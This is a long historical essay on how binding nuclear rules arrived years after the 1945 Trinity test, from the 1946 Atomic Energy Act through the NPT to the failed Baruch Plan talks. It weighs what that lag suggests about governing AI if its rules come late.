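# Nuclear rules that came after the bomb, and what they suggest for governing AI

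## What it means to say that nuclear rules came after the bomb

The United States exploded the first atomic bomb in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945, in a test code-named Trinity. No country then had a statute on atomic energy, and no public treaty mentioned it. Over the next half-century, governments built the law that now covers nuclear technology: licences for reactors, limits on weapons tests, international inspections, and the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), under which most of the world's states have given up the right to build a bomb.

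Since about 2023, people who work on artificial intelligence (AI) have looked to this history for guidance. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, told the US Senate that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites around the world, was a precedent for regulating a new technology. The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* starts from that testimony. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 scholarly works that look for lessons in the comparison, and in September 2026 the nuclear-policy scholar Rebecca Gibbons (2026) called it "ubiquitous" in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*. Much of this writing is about which nuclear institution to copy. A narrower question is whether AI rules could come late and still work, since governments wrote nearly all of the nuclear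 rules late and no nuclear war followed.

### The argument in steps

Spelled out, the reasoning runs like this:

1. States adopted binding nuclear rules only after the first nuclear weapons existed.
2. Some of those rules worked.
3. So AI rules that take effect after transformative AI (AI that changes society on the scale of the industrial revolution) might work too.

The claim that nuclear rules came after the bomb is historical, and anyone can check it from the dates. The claim that some of the rules worked is also historical, but it is about cause and effect, so testing it means comparing what happened with what would have happened without them. The conclusion about AI is an inference by analogy. It also assumes that AI resembles nuclear technology in the respects that made late rules effective, and that the world got through the years without rules by more than luck. People who make the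 argument often leave out these two assumptions.

The argument also has a modest version, that late rules are worth having, and an ambitious one, that the delay did little harm. *Can Artificial Intelligence Be Governed Or Will It Govern Us*, a commentary on the business blog Digital Tonto, leans towards the ambitious version with the line "We contained the nuclear threat". In The National Interest's *AI Regulatory Lessons from the Atomic Age* (2025), Emily de La Bruyère and Nathan Picarsic hold up a late rule, the US Atomic Energy Act of 1954, as a model for clear federal AI rules, but they want those rules now.

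Whether the rules worked depends a lot on the goal. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than could have built them. An essay by Backovsky and Bryson for CIRSD, a Belgrade think tank, credits American policy with "decades of widely effective global governance" of nuclear technology. Another CIRSD essay calls the efforts to curb nuclear and biological weapons "only partly successful", because at most they limited the number of nuclear-armed countries and eventually shrank the superpowers' arsenals. According to Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*, most countries weighed the advantages and drawbacks of a bomb and decided against one, so the rules may deserve less credit for even that success. The rules presumably affected those decisions, but we can't tell how much from the number of nuclear states alone.

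The economist Kaushik Basu draws the opposite lesson from the same dates in *Governing the Unknown*, which The Japan Times (2023) also ran. He argues that the NPT came "23 years too late" and that minimal rules just after the Second World War might have made nuclear disarmament achievable. His counterfactual is no easier to prove than the optimists'. The Arms Control Association's *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (2026) applies Basu's worry about late rules to AI and calls for shaping the technology before "today's choices become tomorrow's constraints".

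### Why the material for a bomb is hard to make

Nuclear rules came after the bomb, but they could still control a physical material. Natural uranium is a mix of isotopes, which are forms of an element with different numbers of neutrons. About 99.3 per cent of it is uranium-238, and only about 0.7 per cent is uranium-235, the isotope that readily sustains a chain reaction. When a neutron strikes a uranium-235 nucleus, the nucleus can split, or fission, releasing energy and two or three new neutrons. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *What is a Chain Reaction?* describes how some of those neutrons split other nuclei, which release more neutrons and continue the reaction.

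The result depends on how many of the new neutrons from each fission cause another fission. In a reactor, operators hold the average at one, so the reaction runs steadily for years, and its heat makes steam to drive a generator. A bomb designer wants the number as close to two as possible. If each fission causes two more, eighty doublings split about 2.4 × 10²⁴ nuclei, close to the number in a kilogram of uranium-235. Each doubling takes roughly a hundred-millionth of a second, so all eighty take less than a microsecond.

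Commercial reactors run on uranium with about 3 to 5 per cent uranium-235, while nuclear weapons use uranium at over 90 per cent, or plutonium, according to the Office of Nuclear Energy's *Beyond Oppenheimer* (2023). Commercial reactor fuel is too dilute to explode like a bomb. A reactor can still melt or burn and scatter radioactive material, but governments wrote separate rules for that danger.

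Raising the share of uranium-235 is called enrichment. It is difficult because the isotopes are too alike chemically for ordinary reactions to separate them. Modern plants turn uranium into a gas and spin it in centrifuges, where the heavier uranium-238 moves towards the wall and the lighter uranium-235 stays near the centre, and operators repeat the step many times (IAEA, *What is Uranium?*, 2023). Plutonium barely exists in nature. It forms inside a reactor when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons, and workers must then extract it chemically from intensely radioactive spent fuel.

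Spending on the Manhattan Project, the wartime American bomb programme, shows that the difficulty lay in making the nuclear material rather than designing the weapon. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* puts spending through the end of 1945 at $1.19 billion for Oak Ridge, Tennessee, $390 million for Hanford, Washington, and $74 million for Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs. Oak Ridge pursued three enrichment technologies in parallel, according to the National Park Service's *What is the Manhattan Project?*, while Hanford produced plutonium. Together, these two sites cost about 21 times as much as Los Alamos.

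A nuclear bomb needs fissile material, which means highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Both are expensive and rare, which made them a control point, a scarce input that outsiders can monitor or withhold. *Technologies Underlying Weapons of Mass Destruction*, a report by the US Congress's former Office of Technology Assessment, states the general principle in reverse: steps that are easy, or that rely on widely available equipment, make poor targets for control.

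Uranium enrichment blurs the line between peaceful and military use. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about seven are uranium-235. Enriching them to 3.5 per cent, the level used in reactor fuel, means removing about 800 of the other atoms. Reaching 90 per cent, which is weapon-grade, means removing only about 192 more. (Real plants lose some uranium-235 along the way, but the proportions are similar.) A country that makes its own reactor fuel has therefore done most of the separation a weapon requires. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Uranium Enrichment* (2021) adds that operators can rearrange the same centrifuges to produce 25 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium, enough for one bomb.

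### Threshold, binding governance and lag

A *capability threshold* is the point at which a dangerous technology first works. For nuclear weapons, that was the Trinity test. *Binding governance* means rules that a state or company is legally obliged to follow, as opposed to pledges, norms or proposals. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a proposal for controlling AI hardware, calls the international kind "hard law", meaning treaties with legal obligations, an institution with authority, and a way of checking compliance. Domestic statutes also count. Under the U.S. *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, a private person who produced fissile material without authority faced up to five years in prison. The pause in testing that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union observed from 1958 does not count, because it was only a pledge, and the Soviet Union dropped it in 1961.

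The *lag* is the time between a capability threshold and the entry into force of a rule that governs it, and *late rules* are those with a positive lag. Proposing a rule does not end the lag. For example, the physicist Alvin Weinberg called for nuclear regulation when he spoke to a Senate committee that was still working on the first American atomic law, according to RSIS (2023), a school of international studies in Singapore.

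The lag between the bomb and a rule can depend on which date is counted as the rule's start. The official catalogue entry for the 1946 Act, *Atomic power. S. 1717, act for development and control of atomic energy* (1946), gives 1 August 1946 as the date of approval. The ban on possessing fissile material began sixty days after the Act took effect, and the new Atomic Energy Commission took control of the programme on 1 January 1947, the date in FRASER's *United States Atomic Energy Commission*. The lag was therefore between one year and nearly a year and a half, depending on the provision. Basu's 23 years for the NPT run from 1945 to 1968, when states first signed it. The lag is almost 25 years if counted to 5 March 1970, when the treaty entered into force.

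### Ten rules and their dates

The table lists ten binding rules and how long after the Trinity test each one came. For treaties, it uses the date of general entry into force, so the lag was longer for states that joined later.

| Rule | In force | Lag from Trinity (years) | Immediate trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 | 1 August 1946 | 1.0 | Hiroshima and Nagasaki; a wartime project with no peacetime law |
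| US Atomic Energy Act of 1954 | 30 August 1954 | 9.1 | Pressure to let private companies build reactors |
| IAEA Statute | 29 July 1957 | 12.0 | President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" proposal of December 1953 |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | 10 October 1963 | 18.2 | Radioactive fallout; the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962 |
| NPT | 5 March 1970 | 24.6 | Fear of many more nuclear-armed states after the French and Chinese tests |
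| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | 3 October 1972 | 27.2 | US and Soviet work on missile defences |
| US Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 | 19 January 1975 | 29.5 | Criticism of one agency for both promoting and policing nuclear power |
| US Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 | 10 March 1978 | 32.6 | India's 1974 test, with plutonium from a reactor meant for peaceful use |
| Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident | 27 October 1986 | 41.3 | The Chernobyl reactor accident of April 1986 |
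| IAEA Model Additional Protocol | 15 May 1997 (text approved; in force state by state) | 51.8 | Discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme after the 1991 Gulf War |

The record looks better than it should because it includes only rules that have taken effect. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which states began signing in 1996, has still not entered into force, so its lag cannot be calculated.

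Many of the rules came long after the Trinity test but soon after the events that prompted them. The accident-notification convention took effect six months after Chernobyl, and the test ban a year after the Cuban crisis. A long lag in the table is therefore often mostly the time a problem took to become visible, and negotiation is a small part of it. This is only mildly encouraging, because several of the prompting events were disasters or near misses, and rule-making that depends on such events works only if people who can negotiate survive each one.

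Trinity is only one possible starting point. The NPT took a little over 31 years from the discovery of fission in Berlin in December 1938. That starting point suits people who think AI has not yet crossed its threshold, and Hatz finds several studies that compare the present to 1938–1945. The NPT took 20.5 years from the first Soviet test on 29 August 1949. That date is also defensible, because an agreement between rivals to limit a weapon means little while only one of them has it. Hatz reports the view of Boudreaux and colleagues that the NPT became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other.

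The bomb is arguably the wrong starting point for judging when rules about reactors arrived. An experimental reactor in Idaho first produced usable electricity in December 1951, and the first full-scale American nuclear power plant, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania, began operating in 1957. Eisenhower signed the 1954 Act on 30 August 1954 (Fenton, 2023, *Atomic Energy Act of 1954*), nine years after the Trinity test but about three years before the start of the commercial industry the Act set out to create.

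The lag changes most when it is counted from each state's own first bomb. The NPT entered into force 17 years after Britain's first test, 10 after France's and 5 after China's. France did not join until 1992, so its lag was 32 years. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, so the treaty has never bound them. Japan and West Germany had no nuclear weapons of their own when they joined in the 1970s, and neither did most other members when they joined.

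The NPT has worked best among states that did not yet have the bomb when it arrived. Its record is much weaker on disarmament, which it calls for from the states that were already armed. A defender of late rules can fairly reply that the bomb's existence was public knowledge by 1970 and several states could have copied it, so a treaty that stopped the copying helped even though it was late. This supports the claim that rules can arrive after the first actor has a technology and still restrain those who do not have it yet, but it gives much less reason to expect them to restrain the first actor. For AI, even the date of the threshold is disputed, so a lag quoted without its starting point is not very informative.

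### A history close to one observation

The ten rows in the table are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) studies the attempts to bring atomic energy under international control between 1944 and 1951. It includes a caveat, labelled "n=1", that the period is to some extent a single observation, because one large shock to the decisions of the time could have produced a different outcome.

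That caveat was about the early years, but it also applies to the decades since. The same two superpowers shaped most of the treaties, and later rules built on earlier ones. The NPT relies on IAEA inspectors, and the Additional Protocol widens those inspectors' powers. If the Cuban crisis had ended in nuclear war, that one event would have prevented most of the rules in the table.

The absence of a nuclear catastrophe in the years before the main treaties is only weak evidence that the risk was low. Suppose someone thinks the chance of catastrophe in those years was either 10 per cent or 50 per cent, and considers the two estimates equally likely. Learning that no catastrophe happened raises the probability that the 10 per cent estimate is right from 50 per cent to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.5), or about 64 per cent. That still leaves a probability of about 36 per cent that the 50 per cent estimate is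 right. Even 64 per cent may be too high, since a large enough war would have left few people alive to make this calculation.

The nuclear record is still a counterexample to the claim that binding rules never take hold once a dangerous technology exists, and the modest version of the argument needs little more than that. But one case cannot show how often late rules succeed, which the ambitious version requires. Zaidi and Dafoe recommend putting less weight on the outcome and studying the decisions along the way: what officials knew, how they formed their beliefs, and how they chose a strategy. Röhrlich's history of the IAEA, for example, shows that states adopted the inspection rules that governments were willing to accept rather than the most foolproof ones available.

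## Attempts at control before and just after the first bomb, 1939 to 1949

Between 1939 and the first bomb test, Trinity, physicists, government advisers and two heads of government tried to control the bomb, but their efforts produced no public law. In June 1946, eleven months after Trinity, the United States proposed that an international body run the dangerous parts of the nuclear industry in every country, including the United States. More than three years of talks produced no treaty. If lateness were the main reason that nuclear rules failed to stop the arms race, this early attempt should have had the best chance of success.

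### Physicists who stopped publishing

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi Germany, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, before anyone knew of a nucleus that would sustain one. He patented the idea, and in 1936 he assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. After he learned of fission in January 1939, he asked physicists in the United States, Britain and France to stop publishing on it, because he feared German scientists would use the results to build a bomb.

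Szilard's secrecy scheme needed almost everyone to join, since a single paper could reveal what the others were hiding. Most of the American and British physicists he approached were willing, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris refused. In April 1939 they published an estimate that each fission releases between three and four neutrons. The figure was too high, but it made a chain reaction look feasible. Two days later, two chemists in Hamburg wrote to the German war ministry about the prospect of nuclear explosives. Since the French were publishing, Szilard and his colleague Enrico Fermi released their results too.

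A second campaign to keep fission research secret, in 1940, went better. A reactor running on natural uranium needs a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them. Fermi had found that pure graphite would work, and under pressure from Szilard he kept the measurement to himself. A committee in Washington began asking journals to hold back papers on fission, and physicists complied though no law required it. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US Congress, points out that American scientists adopted secrecy on their own, well before the Manhattan Project began.

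The silence may have hindered the German project. In early 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe tested impure graphite and concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons, and the German project settled on heavy water, which was scarce. Fermi's unpublished figure might have corrected the mistake. Historians differ on how much the error mattered, because the German project also lacked money and priority. In 1942, however, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American papers on fission had vanished from the journals, inferred that there was a secret weapons project, and wrote to Stalin. In a 2015 case study of Szilard for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Katja Grace judges that he had limited success with other physicists, which seems fair.

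### Wartime deals between two governments

Before Trinity, the only international rules on the bomb that bound any government were secret agreements, chiefly between the United States and Britain. In the Quebec Agreement of 19 August 1943, President Franklin Roosevelt and Prime Minister Winston Churchill agreed that neither country would use the bomb against the other, and that each would need the other's consent to use it against anyone else or to pass information about it to third parties. The clause on use was applied once, on 4 July 1945, twelve days before Trinity, when British representatives formally agreed to the use of the bomb against Japan.

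The agreement was only weakly binding. No legislature had approved it, it set no penalty for a breach, and the public could not read its text until 1954. When Congress cut off most atomic cooperation with Britain in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, few members knew what Roosevelt had promised. Harry Truman became president when Roosevelt died in April 1945. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, he learned late of a wartime agreement with Churchill to cooperate on atomic development and then ignored it. Britain gave up its right of consent in January 1948.

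The two governments also tried to corner the world's uranium. In June 1944 they set up the Combined Development Trust, a joint buying agency under General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project. Its main target was the Shinkolobwe mine in the Belgian Congo. The mine's ore was typically 65 per cent uranium, the highest content in the world, according to *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026), an article for Los Alamos National Laboratory. In September 1944 Belgium agreed to give the Trust first refusal on the Congo's uranium. Groves predicted that the Trust would control 90 per cent of the world's high-grade ore by the end of the war, and in December 1945 he put its share of world uranium output at 97 per cent.

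This was the first attempt to control nuclear weapons by controlling the supply of uranium, and it probably delayed the Soviet bomb somewhat. Groves thought the Soviet Union would need a revolution in extraction methods to use the poor ore left to it. But in 1945 Soviet teams took roughly 100 tonnes of uranium compounds from Germany, and the Soviet government then opened mines in Central Asia, Czechoslovakia and eastern Germany. The near-monopoly of the best ore did not stop the Soviet Union because it was willing to pay for worse ore.

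### Advice that bound nobody

Other wartime attempts were only advice. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr saw Churchill in May 1944 and Roosevelt in August. He wanted them to tell the Soviet Union about the project and start talks on international control, because he expected an arms race otherwise. His memorandum to Roosevelt called for a full exchange of information and a guarantee of common security, but it left out how inspection would work and what would happen to existing plants. Bohr believed he had made a good case, but Zaidi and Dafoe report that Roosevelt's main impression was that Bohr might be a security risk. Churchill thought him "very near the edge of mortal crimes". In September the two leaders rejected his proposal in writing.

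That same month Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran American wartime science, sent a memorandum to Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War. They thought that other countries could catch up within four years and that the United States could not keep monopolising the raw materials. They recommended sharing the science but not the manufacturing details, and having an international organisation carry out inspections. Stimson put the problem to Truman on 25 April 1945, thirteen days into the new presidency. He warned that controlling the weapon would require rights of inspection that no government had ever considered. Little serious work followed, because officials were busy with the war against Japan, the founding of the United Nations and the rebuilding of Europe.

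In June 1945 a group of project scientists in Chicago, led by James Franck, asked the government not to use the bomb on Japan without warning. They proposed demonstrating it to representatives of the United Nations in an uninhabited place. They argued that a surprise attack would start an arms race and destroy the trust that any later agreement on control would need. Five days later, a panel of four senior scientists advised that they saw no acceptable alternative to direct military use.

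### How secrecy kept lawmakers out

Nearly all members of Congress voted money for the Manhattan Project without knowing what it was for, so they could not have passed a public law on it. The secrecy was defensible in wartime because a debate on atomic energy would have alerted Germany. But it meant that when the bomb became public in August 1945, no legislature had considered how to govern it and no ministry had a detailed plan.

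Secrecy also distorted officials' later decisions. From November 1945 Groves usually said that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb. His confidence rested partly on the uranium purchases, which he treated as a state secret, so few people could check his reasoning. Bush, Conant and Szilard expected a much shorter monopoly, but the project's secrecy rules stifled them. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, about four years after Trinity, close to what Bush and Conant had estimated.

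Even American war planners did not know how many atomic bombs the country had. Their January 1946 plan to attack 17 Soviet cities assumed a supply of 196, half of them in reserve, but the country had only about seven at the end of that year. Truman was visibly shocked in 1947 when he learned how few there were. The people deciding whether to trade away the American monopoly therefore had a poor idea of the size of the stockpile, and most of them greatly overestimated how long the monopoly would last.

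### The opening after Hiroshima

Governments moved quickly once the bomb was public. On 15 November 1945 the United States, Britain and Canada jointly called for international control. They argued that the weapon was unprecedented, that no adequate defence against it existed, and that no country could keep a monopoly on it. Stalin agreed in December to a United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, and the General Assembly created it in January 1946.

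The proposals that followed were far more radical than anything else in the diplomacy of the time. Zaidi and Dafoe note that even the new United Nations Charter placed no comparable obligations on states within their own borders. They think several conditions made such proposals possible. The public and officials expected any future major war to be atomic, and many people felt that ordinary politics had just failed catastrophically. Governments were already building new international institutions, and the atomic scientists had become famous and were lobbying hard for control.

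Some of the support was less high-minded. James Byrnes, the Secretary of State, set up a committee on the subject partly to keep atomic diplomacy away from Congress. Stimson had wanted the Soviet Union to liberalise at home in return for atomic information, but in September 1945 he dropped the demand and called for a covenant between the great powers. He was about to retire, which made it easier to propose something bold. In September 1945 about 70 per cent of Americans opposed sharing the secret of the bomb, although 90 per cent thought the country could not keep it for long.

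Officials in Washington were already quarrelling about the order of steps. Bush's plan of November 1945 began with sharing basic science, then moved to inspections, and finally to converting American bombs to peaceful uses. The State Department's version allowed a later stage to begin before an earlier one was complete. Byrnes left key passages on stages out of the proposal he took to Moscow in December. Truman was angry and made him put them back.

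### The Acheson-Lilienthal Report

Byrnes's committee, under Dean Acheson, gave the detailed work to five consultants. Their chairman was David Lilienthal, who ran a public power company, and their leading scientist was J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime head of Los Alamos. They started on 23 January 1946 and finished in less than eight weeks. Their report, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), is usually known as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. In it, they first considered and unanimously rejected the obvious scheme, in which countries promise not to build bombs and inspectors check that they don't.

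Much of the work is the same whether the goal is electricity or a bomb, so an inspector at a lawful plant would have to judge its owner's intentions. The consultants cited an estimate that a single enrichment plant would need 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as instruments. They doubted that good scientists would accept such dreary police work. Inspectors who did no research would also fall behind the field, and so would not know how to search for new types of factory. Each country's suspicion of the others would also give it a motive to start its own secret programme.

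The consultants proposed changing what counted as a violation. If countries may mine uranium for peaceful purposes, inspectors have to find out how each mine's output will be used, but if only an international agency may mine it, any other mine is illegal whatever its owner plans to do with the ore. The consultants called the opening of an unauthorized mine a "red light" because nobody would have to wait for proof of misuse.

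They named the agency the Atomic Development Authority. It would:

- own or lease every useful deposit of uranium and of thorium, a metal that reactors can turn into bomb material, and run the mines
- own and operate all enrichment plants and all reactors that produced plutonium in quantity
- do all research on atomic explosives, so that its staff would be the first to learn of new dangers
- license countries and companies to do safer work, such as running small research reactors and some power reactors, with fuel leased from the Authority

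The Authority would spread its plants and stockpiles among countries to keep a strategic balance. A government could still seize the plants on its own soil, but everyone would see it happen, and other countries would have plants nearby that they could use to respond. The plan therefore offered warning time but could not guarantee that no country would build a bomb.

The consultants left most of the timetable to negotiation, insisting only that control of raw materials come early, because everything else depended on it. The United States would release its knowledge in steps, starting with the theoretical knowledge other governments needed to discuss the plan and ending with the design of the bomb. Acheson's committee, which included Groves, estimated that the first disclosures might shorten a five-year foreign bomb programme by up to a year. The committee added in its covering letter that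 the plan did not require the United States to stop making bombs when talks began or when the Authority opened.

### Why denaturing failed

The line between safe and dangerous activities depended heavily on denaturing, which meant mixing fissile material with another isotope of the same element so that it would still work in a reactor but not readily in a bomb. Uranium-235, for instance, can be diluted with uranium-238. Ordinary chemistry cannot separate the isotopes again, which is also why enrichment is difficult.

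Barnard and colleagues estimated that a country that diverted the fuel from a denatured power reactor would need two or three years to make a small number of weapons from it. That made such reactors safe enough for countries or companies to run. The Authority would have to generate about one kilowatt in its own dangerous reactors for every kilowatt in the safe ones, so about half of all atomic power could be under national control. Without denaturing, nearly the whole industry would have had to be international, which would have been much harder for any government to accept.

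Other scientists and Groves attacked the idea of denaturing as soon as the plan became public. On 9 April 1946, less than two weeks after releasing the report, the State Department published a clarification by twelve Manhattan Project scientists, including Oppenheimer. They wrote in the State Department's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946) that denaturing would be helpful but could not alone provide adequate safety. A country could build a plant to remove the added isotope and process enough material for a significant number of bombs in one to three years, or in only some months if it already had the plant. For certain materials, denaturing would only make the bomb weaker. The New York Times reported the doubts on 10 April, but in June Time's *International Faces to the Sun* still repeated the planners' view that no country could secretly restore a dangerous amount of denatured material.

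In 1962 the United States successfully tested a bomb made with reactor-grade plutonium, which contains a large share of the isotopes that were supposed to make it unusable in a bomb. Diluted uranium, like today's reactor fuel, is unusable in a bomb until someone enriches it again. Barnard and colleagues wrote that enrichment plants would probably always be as huge as those at Oak Ridge, but that this was "not a law of nature". Centrifuges later made smaller plants possible.

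The plan also assumed that rich uranium deposits were rare. Summerscales writes that by the 1950s prospectors had found far more uranium than expected, and that owning the mines was no longer a workable basis for control. Even if governments had adopted the plan in 1946, it would have needed major changes within about a decade.

### Baruch's changes and Gromyko's reply

In March 1946 Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the American proposal, largely because Congress and conservatives trusted him. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for someone else's plan. On 14 June he told the new UN commission that it faced "a choice between the quick and the dead", in a speech reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946).

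OSTI's *International Control*, part of a US Energy Department history, treats enforcement as Baruch's one major change. The consultants had avoided the subject so as not to suggest distrust of the Soviet Union. Baruch wanted guaranteed punishment for violations, with no veto for the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, a simple majority would decide instead. Zaidi and Dafoe count other changes as important too. Baruch left mining and refining to private industry and insisted on a survey of Soviet resources as a first step.

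Baruch's offer to give up the American bombs was conditional, and *312 Evatt to Chifley and Makin*, a cable from Australia's external affairs minister, quotes the terms. Once an adequate system of control was in effective operation, with punishments in place, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of its existing ones as the treaty required, and hand over its know-how. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) puts the condition more bluntly, saying the United States would give up its stockpile only after the Authority could ensure that no other state was able to build a bomb.

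The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied five days later with a plan that reversed the order. *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (Gromyko, 1946) proposed to ban atomic weapons first. According to *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, a newspaper report from that month, countries would destroy their stocks within three months and pass laws with severe penalties within six. Since only the United States had any bombs, it alone would have disarmed at once.

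| | Acheson-Lilienthal Report, March 1946 | Baruch Plan, June 1946 | Gromyko Plan, June 1946 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium mines | International authority owns or leases them and runs them | Private industry runs them under the authority's supervision | Stay in national hands |
| Enrichment plants and plutonium reactors | International authority | International authority | Stay in national hands, with a ban on weapons |
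| First step | Control of raw materials | Survey of raw materials, including Soviet ones | Ban on atomic weapons |
| Inspection | Part of the authority's work, simplified by its monopoly | Part of the authority's work | A UN committee to oversee compliance, with no detailed inspection system |
| Existing US bombs | Given up at a stage left to negotiation | Disposed of once controls are working | Destroyed within three months |
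| Security Council veto | Not addressed | No veto on punishment | Veto stays |
| Punishment | Not addressed | Swift and certain, by international action | Each country punishes violators under its own laws |

Both sides had good reasons to object. *Soviet's Proposal*, another newspaper report, describes Gromyko defending punishment by national governments on grounds of sovereignty. Eelco van Kleffens, the Dutch delegate, listed failed weapons bans in reply and pointed out that the major powers had kept researching gas and germ weapons after the 1925 protocol. A ban on atomic weapons would have been even harder to trust, because the Soviet Union could have kept building a bomb in secret after the Americans destroyed theirs.

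The Soviet Union disliked Baruch's stages. Henry Wallace, the US Secretary of Commerce, told Truman in July 1946 that the Soviets' only two bargaining chips were American ignorance of their scientific progress and of their uranium. Baruch's survey would have exposed the uranium at the start, while the United States kept its bombs and could still walk away. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto". The newspaper Pravda asked why the Americans could go on making bombs through most of the process.

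Baruch nevertheless spent much of his effort on the formal veto, which mattered less. Acheson, Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann all argued that if a great power broke the treaty, no Security Council vote would settle whether the others went to war. But Baruch had told the American public that the veto issue was essential, so he had little room to compromise on it.

### The vote and the end of the talks

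By the autumn of 1946 the Soviet position looked weak because it seemed to reject any checking. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, in which the historian David Holloway discusses cables between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, describes their response. In October a Soviet scientific adviser warned that the delegation was too passive. In November Molotov suggested calling for permanent international control with special inspection bodies, and Stalin approved. The two men wanted to deny the United States any political benefit from its monopoly, and a reasonable-sounding alternative served that purpose. Holloway does not take the proposal as a sign that either of them thought an agreement possible or desirable.

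On 30 December 1946 the commission approved a report based on Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, never adopted the report, and in March 1947 it sent the problem back to the commission. Wu's chronology lists a second report in September 1947 and a third in May 1948, in which the negotiators admitted they had reached a stalemate.

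The General Assembly pressed the two sides to keep talking, but by then they were mostly repeating themselves. According to United Nations records of an Assembly debate after more than three years of talks, one speaker contrasted the effectively enforced ban that most members favoured with the Soviet offer of a ban without effective enforcement. The speaker also complained that the Soviet delegate was again quoting the March 1946 covering letter out of context. The talks stopped in November 1949, about three months after the first Soviet test.

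### Why international control failed

Zaidi and Dafoe judge that there were more than enough causes to produce the failure. Stalin was probably the most important. He had launched a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch's speech. He did not appear to fear an arms race, and he opposed letting foreign inspectors into the country. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up the American ones. A diplomat's recollection is weak evidence alone, but the cables and the timing of the crash programme support it.

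American support for international control was broad, but few powerful people were strongly committed to it. The armed forces had demobilised after the war, and planners counted on the bomb to offset the much larger Soviet army in Europe. Officials who expected the United States to stay ahead for a decade or more didn't see an arms race as very dangerous. In February 1946 news of Soviet atomic spying turned many Americans against cooperation, and by mid-year Truman had lost interest. Baruch and his advisers believed that if the talks failed, the United States would still dominate in atomic weapons for decades, so they had little reason to make concessions.

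The order of the stages would have been a serious problem even for more willing governments. Only one side had bombs, so almost any order would have left somebody exposed partway through. Inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would also have shown it where to bomb Soviet plants. Zaidi and Dafoe therefore doubt that better-informed or better-organised policymaking would have saved the plan, and think a signed agreement might soon have broken down.

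The United States may have missed an opportunity for agreement. Summerscales writes that the Soviets were cautiously interested in the Acheson-Lilienthal Report and turned against the plan only after Baruch had revised it. Oppenheimer wrote in 1948 that Soviet non-cooperation was an essential part of the explanation for the failure, but not all of it. He criticised the United States for relying on UN forums instead of approaching Soviet leaders directly, and for preaching openness while guarding its own secrets. These are fair criticisms of American diplomacy, but they don't show that Stalin would have accepted a better offer. Oppenheimer himself had lost hope in the talks by 1947, when he asked Baruch's successor to withdraw from them. Baruch's changes probably made the failure quicker and more bitter but didn't cause it. This is uncertain because the evidence about the Soviet side is weaker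 than the evidence about the American side.

The same record casts some doubt on Basu's view that minimal rules just after the war might have made disarmament achievable, because governments did try to control the bomb almost immediately. Basu could reply that they attempted a very large scheme, and that nobody offered Stalin a simpler one. Stimson had suggested a simpler offer in September 1945, under which the Soviet Union would not build a bomb, and the West would share peaceful technology and promise not to use its own bombs. But his plan had no way to check compliance, and Stalin's bomb programme was already under way.

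Zaidi and Dafoe can imagine success only under very different conditions. In one counterfactual, Stalin dies in the autumn of 1945 and more accommodating successors accept a junior role. In others, the two powers have fewer conflicting interests in Europe and Asia, leaders worry far more about the long-term danger of an arms race, or the Soviet Union already matches the United States in nuclear and conventional strength, which would make an equal bargain easier to find. Parity is the most interesting case for the argument about late rules because it did eventually arrive. It suggests that a deal can become easier after a second country has the dangerous technology, although the world has to avoid catastrophe until then.

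Their last counterfactual is that the United States stops the Soviet programme by force. Several American generals favoured this at the time, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell, otherwise friendly to pacifism, wanted Washington to threaten war. But the American public was tired of war, and the country had only 13 bombs at the end of 1947 and poor information about where to drop them. An attack would probably have led to a Soviet invasion of western Europe and millions of deaths. Control achieved that way would have been hard to call a success for governance.

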